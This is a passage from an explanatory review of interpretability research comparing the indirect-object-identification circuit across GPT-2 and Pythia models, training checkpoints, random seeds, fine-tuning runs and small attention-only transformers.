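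Comparing models within one family avoids most of these problems, because the GPT-2 models share a tokenizer and a position scheme, as do the Pythia models. Both models in a comparison must also be able to do the task. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) studied how 18 models retrieve information from a text and analysed only the model-task pairs with an accuracy above 70%. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) left Pythia-70M out of its test of the IOI algorithm because that model does not learn the task.

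### What counts as the same circuit

Attention heads keep their numbers throughout a training run, so researchers can compare head 4.6 directly across checkpoints. They cannot match heads by number across runs with different random seeds, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. Models of different sizes also have different numbers of heads.

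Researchers therefore need looser criteria:

| Criterion | Test | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same head types | Score every head for copying, induction and so on, with the same cutoffs in both models | Which heads pass information to which |
| Same algorithm | Patch each step and measure how much of the effect comes from the expected head types | What information the heads pass on |
| Same share of heads | Compare the size of the circuits, or their overlap where head numbers correspond | What the heads do |

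### Pythia across training and size

Tigges and colleagues followed IOI through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints for each size. They measured performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion. Throughout, they used 70 prompts from Wang and colleagues' generator and replaced S2 with the IO name in the corrupted prompts. If all 15 templates are present, that is an average of fewer than five prompts per template, too few to show whether a model learns some wordings earlier than others.

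All models except the smallest ended with about the same logit difference. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same pace as Pythia-160M. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models improved at the task or just before. At 2.1 million tokens per step, this is roughly steps 950 to 3,800 out of 143,000. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the time name movers take to form may limit how fast even a large model can learn IOI.

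Which heads fill these roles can change later in training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model's performance stayed stable. A circuit diagram from step 10,000 would therefore show head 4.6 as a name mover, which it no longer is at step 20,000.

To test whether the algorithm changed as well, Tigges and colleagues classified the heads again at each checkpoint and calculated a ratio for each step of the circuit:

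share = effect of the expected head types / effect of all heads that could act at that step

| Effect on | Expected head types |
|---|---|
| the logits | name movers and copy suppression heads |
| the name movers | S-inhibition heads |
| the S-inhibition heads | induction and duplicate token heads |

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the first step. They stayed fairly level over training in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, even when individual heads changed roles. This is good evidence that the broad sequence of steps is stable. The evidence for the last step is weaker because any head with an above-average score counted as an induction or duplicate token head.

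The ratios also don't measure what information the heads pass on. Franco and colleagues found that signals vary mainly with wording in Pythia-160M but with name order in GPT-2 small, which is compatible with high shares in both models.

Even heads of the same type can affect the task differently in different models. Copy suppression heads attend to an earlier word that the model is already likely to predict, and lower its score. In GPT-2 small, these heads are the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score. In Pythia, they mostly lower the repeated name's score, which helps the model choose the correct name. The circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate token heads, but the circuits in the larger Pythia models have them.

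Circuit size tends to grow with model size, with a correlation of 0.72 for IOI. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of each model's performance, and found that larger models spread the same role over more heads. The heads and MLPs in the larger circuits also changed less from one checkpoint to the next. Using the same prompts each time rules out sampling differences as a cause of these changes, but a small change in the weights could still move a component close to the cutoff into or out of the circuit. A head losing its role, as head 4.6 did, is therefore better evidence of reorganisation than a change in which components the circuit includes.

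### A dip below chance early in training

Before Pythia models learn IOI, they go through a period when they give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that Pythia-160M's accuracy at choosing between the two names fell to 31.7% at step 2,000. Pythia-410M's accuracy was also lowest at step 2,000, and Pythia-1B's at step 1,000. Pythia-160M kept improving at predicting text in general during this period, so the drop was not visible in its overall training loss.

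The same patch has opposite effects before and after the model learns the task. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at S2 in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia-160M with either activations from a prompt that had a third name at S2 or random vectors of the same length.

| Average logit difference | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | −0.753 | 3.790 |
| S2 from a prompt with a third name | 0.200 | −0.333 |
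| Random vectors at S2 | 0.167 | −0.336 |

Removing the information at S2 improves the early model's performance on IOI but severely reduces the mature model's. Patching in random vectors works as well as patching in the third name, so the effect comes from losing the original activation rather than adding a new name. A researcher who patched only the early checkpoint would conclude that S2 harms performance.

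Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the wrong preference to heads that copy the repeated name. They chose these heads on one set of prompts, then replaced the heads' outputs at END with averages over prompts in which no name repeats. This raised the logit difference by 0.804 in Pythia-160M, 0.285 in Pythia-410M and 0.381 in Pythia-1B. The prompts for the averages and the final test shared neither names nor templates, so the result does not depend on reusing the same sentences. Changing the name that these heads read at S1 shifted their contribution towards the new name, which is direct evidence of copying.

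The head that later suppresses the repeated name has barely started working at this stage. In Pythia-160M, it gives S2 less than 1% of its attention. Putting the corresponding head's final weights into the early model recovered 35% to 68% of the total improvement in the logit difference, depending on model size, so other changes must also contribute.

These results fit the timing that Tigges and colleagues found. Step 2,000 corresponds to about 4.2 billion tokens, in the middle of the period when name movers appear. The results also fit their observation that performance rarely falls once a model has begun to learn a task, since the dip comes before learning begins.

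Dahiya and Blondin found that nine more 160-million-parameter models, each with a different random seed, data order or set of initial weights, all fell below 50%, with an average minimum of 27.7%. In the official Pythia-160M, the minimum was 30.0% with new templates and the original names, and 34.2% with new templates and new names. The dip also persisted with names of several tokens, scored by the log-probability of the full name. This last check covers only the model's output and does not identify the heads that process longer names.

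### GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small, but uses the same tokenizer. In a preliminary study of IOI in this model, Wang and colleagues found that a small set of heads again had most of the direct effect on the logits. But some of these heads did not attend to either name, so they could not all be name movers like those in GPT-2 small.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, traced the circuit further back and described familiar steps, in which the model detects a duplicate, inhibition heads respond to it, and mover heads copy a name. This account need not conflict with Wang and colleagues' observation, which concerns the heads that write directly to the output. Some of those heads could do other work alongside these steps.

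Merullo and colleagues then kept the model fixed and changed the task. In the Colored Objects task, the prompt lists several objects with their colours and the model has to name the colour of one of them. Among the most important heads for the two tasks, 25 of 32 (78%) were the same. The main difference was that another process replaced the inhibition step. Heads can therefore overlap heavily even when one step of the algorithm changes. If two templates for the same task shared 78% of their heads, that alone would be weak evidence of an identical mechanism.

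### Models that differ only in their random seed

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture. The five differ from one another only in their random seed. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on IOI.

He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. They replaced the activations of a set of heads with those from a second prompt, and counted a success if the model then gave the second prompt's answer. For each model, they chose the 14 most influential heads and tested all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

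GPT-2 small needed three heads to reach the required success rate, while the other five models needed two each. In each of those five, exactly one pair among the 144 heads was sufficient. We cannot infer the effect of the seed from the difference between GPT-2 small and the others, because GPT-2 small also had a different training recipe. Comparing the five models at a stricter cutoff of 95% gives better evidence, since some needed two heads and others needed three.

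The change from two heads to three may be smaller than it looks. With a 95% cutoff, if the best pair of heads succeeds 95.1% of the time in one model and 94.9% in another, the minimum is two heads in the first model and at least three in the second. He and colleagues emphasise this sensitivity to the cutoff. In one language model, the minimum at 95% went from two heads to three and back again during the second half of training. Reporting the best pair's success rate alongside the minimum would show whether the models really differ.

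These small numbers also do not mean that 23 of the 26 heads in the 2022 circuit are unnecessary. In He and colleagues' test, the other heads still run normally, and a few late heads can carry an answer that many earlier heads helped to compute. The 2022 faithfulness test ablates every head outside the circuit, so the circuit must include those earlier heads too.

### Fine-tuning GPT-2 small on IOI

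Fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps the tokenizer, architecture and head numbers, so researchers can track individual heads. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili did this tracking in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 IOI prompts from the original 15 templates and 100 names, for up to 100 passes through the data. They then searched for the circuit again with path patching, the method Wang and colleagues had used.

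| Epochs | Full model's logit difference | New circuit | Gap between the new circuit and the original 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The last column compares the new circuit with the original heads, using the fine-tuned weights for both. After three epochs, the original heads score 2.2 lower than the new circuit. After 100 epochs, the gap is 0.41 out of 26.65, so the original heads alone produce nearly all of the much larger score.

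Chhabra and colleagues call this change "amplification". Name mover 9.9 attends less to the subject than before. Head 10.10, originally a backup name mover, begins to act as a regular one, and its direct contribution to the logit difference rises from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers, which still oppose the right answer, also become stronger.

The scores come from the data that Chhabra and colleagues used for fine-tuning, so the scores don't show whether the stronger circuit would handle new names or wordings any better. After 100 passes, the model may have memorised many of the prompts. GPT-2 small already preferred the right name on about 99% of the original prompts, so most of the rise from 3.55 to 26.83 is added confidence rather than accuracy.

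Models fine-tuned on other text are a better guide to ordinary use. A version trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had a logit difference of 3.46, close to the original model's. Versions trained on mathematics and on instructions had logit differences of 4.5 and 5.39. The new circuit found in each version reproduced at least 96.8% of that version's logit difference.

**Training on wrong answers.** Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on three altered datasets:

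- With a random name as the answer, the name movers lost their ability to copy the IO, and the S-inhibition heads began to suppress both names. After three epochs, "Mary" was still the top answer to one test prompt, but its logit was only 0.30 above that of "Elizabeth", a name absent from the prompt.
- With the subject as the answer, the logit difference fell to −11.06 after five epochs. The name movers now raised the subject's logit, and the negative name movers lowered it.
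- With a random name at S2 and the IO still as the answer, there was no significant change in the circuit.

The damage mostly affected heads in the original circuit. When Chhabra and colleagues retrained the first two models on correct prompts, both relearned the task, using circuits similar to the original. The new circuits reproduced 95% and 96% of the models' scores, and the mechanism was stronger than before the damage.

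This recovery shows that the damage was reversible under the conditions of the study, but not that GPT-2 small would always develop this circuit, because both rounds of fine-tuning started from weights that already contained most of it. All the experiments also used the same 15 templates, apart from the altered names, so testing with other wording might reveal damage that retraining did not repair.

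### Training a small model only on IOI

Training from random weights removes that head start. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced IOI to two symbolic forms:

- start, John, Mary, Mary, middle → John
- start, John, Mary, John, middle → Mary

"Start" and "middle" are special tokens. With six names, there are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 possible sequences. The models had no MLPs or normalisation, and their residual stream had eight dimensions, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small.

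A model with one layer and two heads answered every sequence correctly. With only one head, it gave each name in the prompt a probability of about 50%. A short calculation shows why one head is not enough, assuming that it treats all names alike. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be its attention to the three names in order. If it simply copies what it attends to, it needs:

- w₁ > w₂ + w₃ when the second name repeats
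- w₂ > w₁ + w₃ when the first name repeats

The first two names and the final token are the same in both cases, so the ratio of w₁ to w₂ cannot change, and the head cannot meet both conditions. It could instead lower the score of every name it attends to. The repeated name would then score lowest, but the four names absent from the prompt would score highest.

The second head solves this problem. Adhikari found that the first head mostly adds the two names, while the second mostly adds the difference between them:

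(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

The scoring rule therefore affects how many heads the task requires. A logit difference excludes the four absent names, so a single head that lowers repeated names could score perfectly. To choose the right name from the whole vocabulary, the model must also favour names in the prompt.

A model with two layers and one head in each also did well, by passing information from the first layer to the second. The 2025 version describes this mainly as an interaction between queries and values, while the abstract of Adhikari's 2026 version refers to queries and keys. The exact mechanism is therefore less certain than the finding that two quite different designs can do the task.

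Adhikari suggests that circuits in large pretrained models may be overly complex because the models perform many tasks. The experiment shows that two heads can solve symbolic IOI, but not that GPT-2 small's other heads are redundant. GPT-2 small must also recognise that a name should come next, find names at varying positions and predict every other kind of text. The tiny model saw all 60 sequences in every training batch, always with the names at the same positions, so the experiment did not test new names or layouts. Without position information, the model's accuracy fell to about 70%.

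### Changing the model and the wording together

Most of these studies change the model but use the same kind of prompts, so they cannot show whether a template's effect depends on the model. Rai and colleagues varied both and found that the circuits that transferred between prompt versions differed from model to model. But their three models come from different families, so differences in tokenizer, size and training could all contribute.

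Variengien and Winsor covered a wider range, from GPT-2 small to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with retrieval tasks instead of IOI. In one task, the model reads a story and answers a question about it. Suppose the first prompt asks for the city in its story, while the second asks for the main character in another story. Variengien and Winsor copied the residual stream at the last token from the first prompt into the second. In Pythia-2.8B, the result depended on the layer:

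| Layer of the patch | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| Before 13 | the character in the second story |
| 15 or 16 | the city in the second story |
| After 27 | the city in the first story |

The middle layers therefore carry the question separately from the story. The same pattern appeared in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task. It also held when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after. The prompts can differ in layout because the patch affects only the last position, so their earlier tokens do not have to match.

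The individual heads were much less consistent. In Pythia-2.8B, Variengien and Winsor found heads that helped retrieve the city only when it had a particular name, such as Cusco. This was a small case study of one model, but it shows that the list of heads can change with a single word in the prompt, even when a description in terms of layers holds across many models and wordings.
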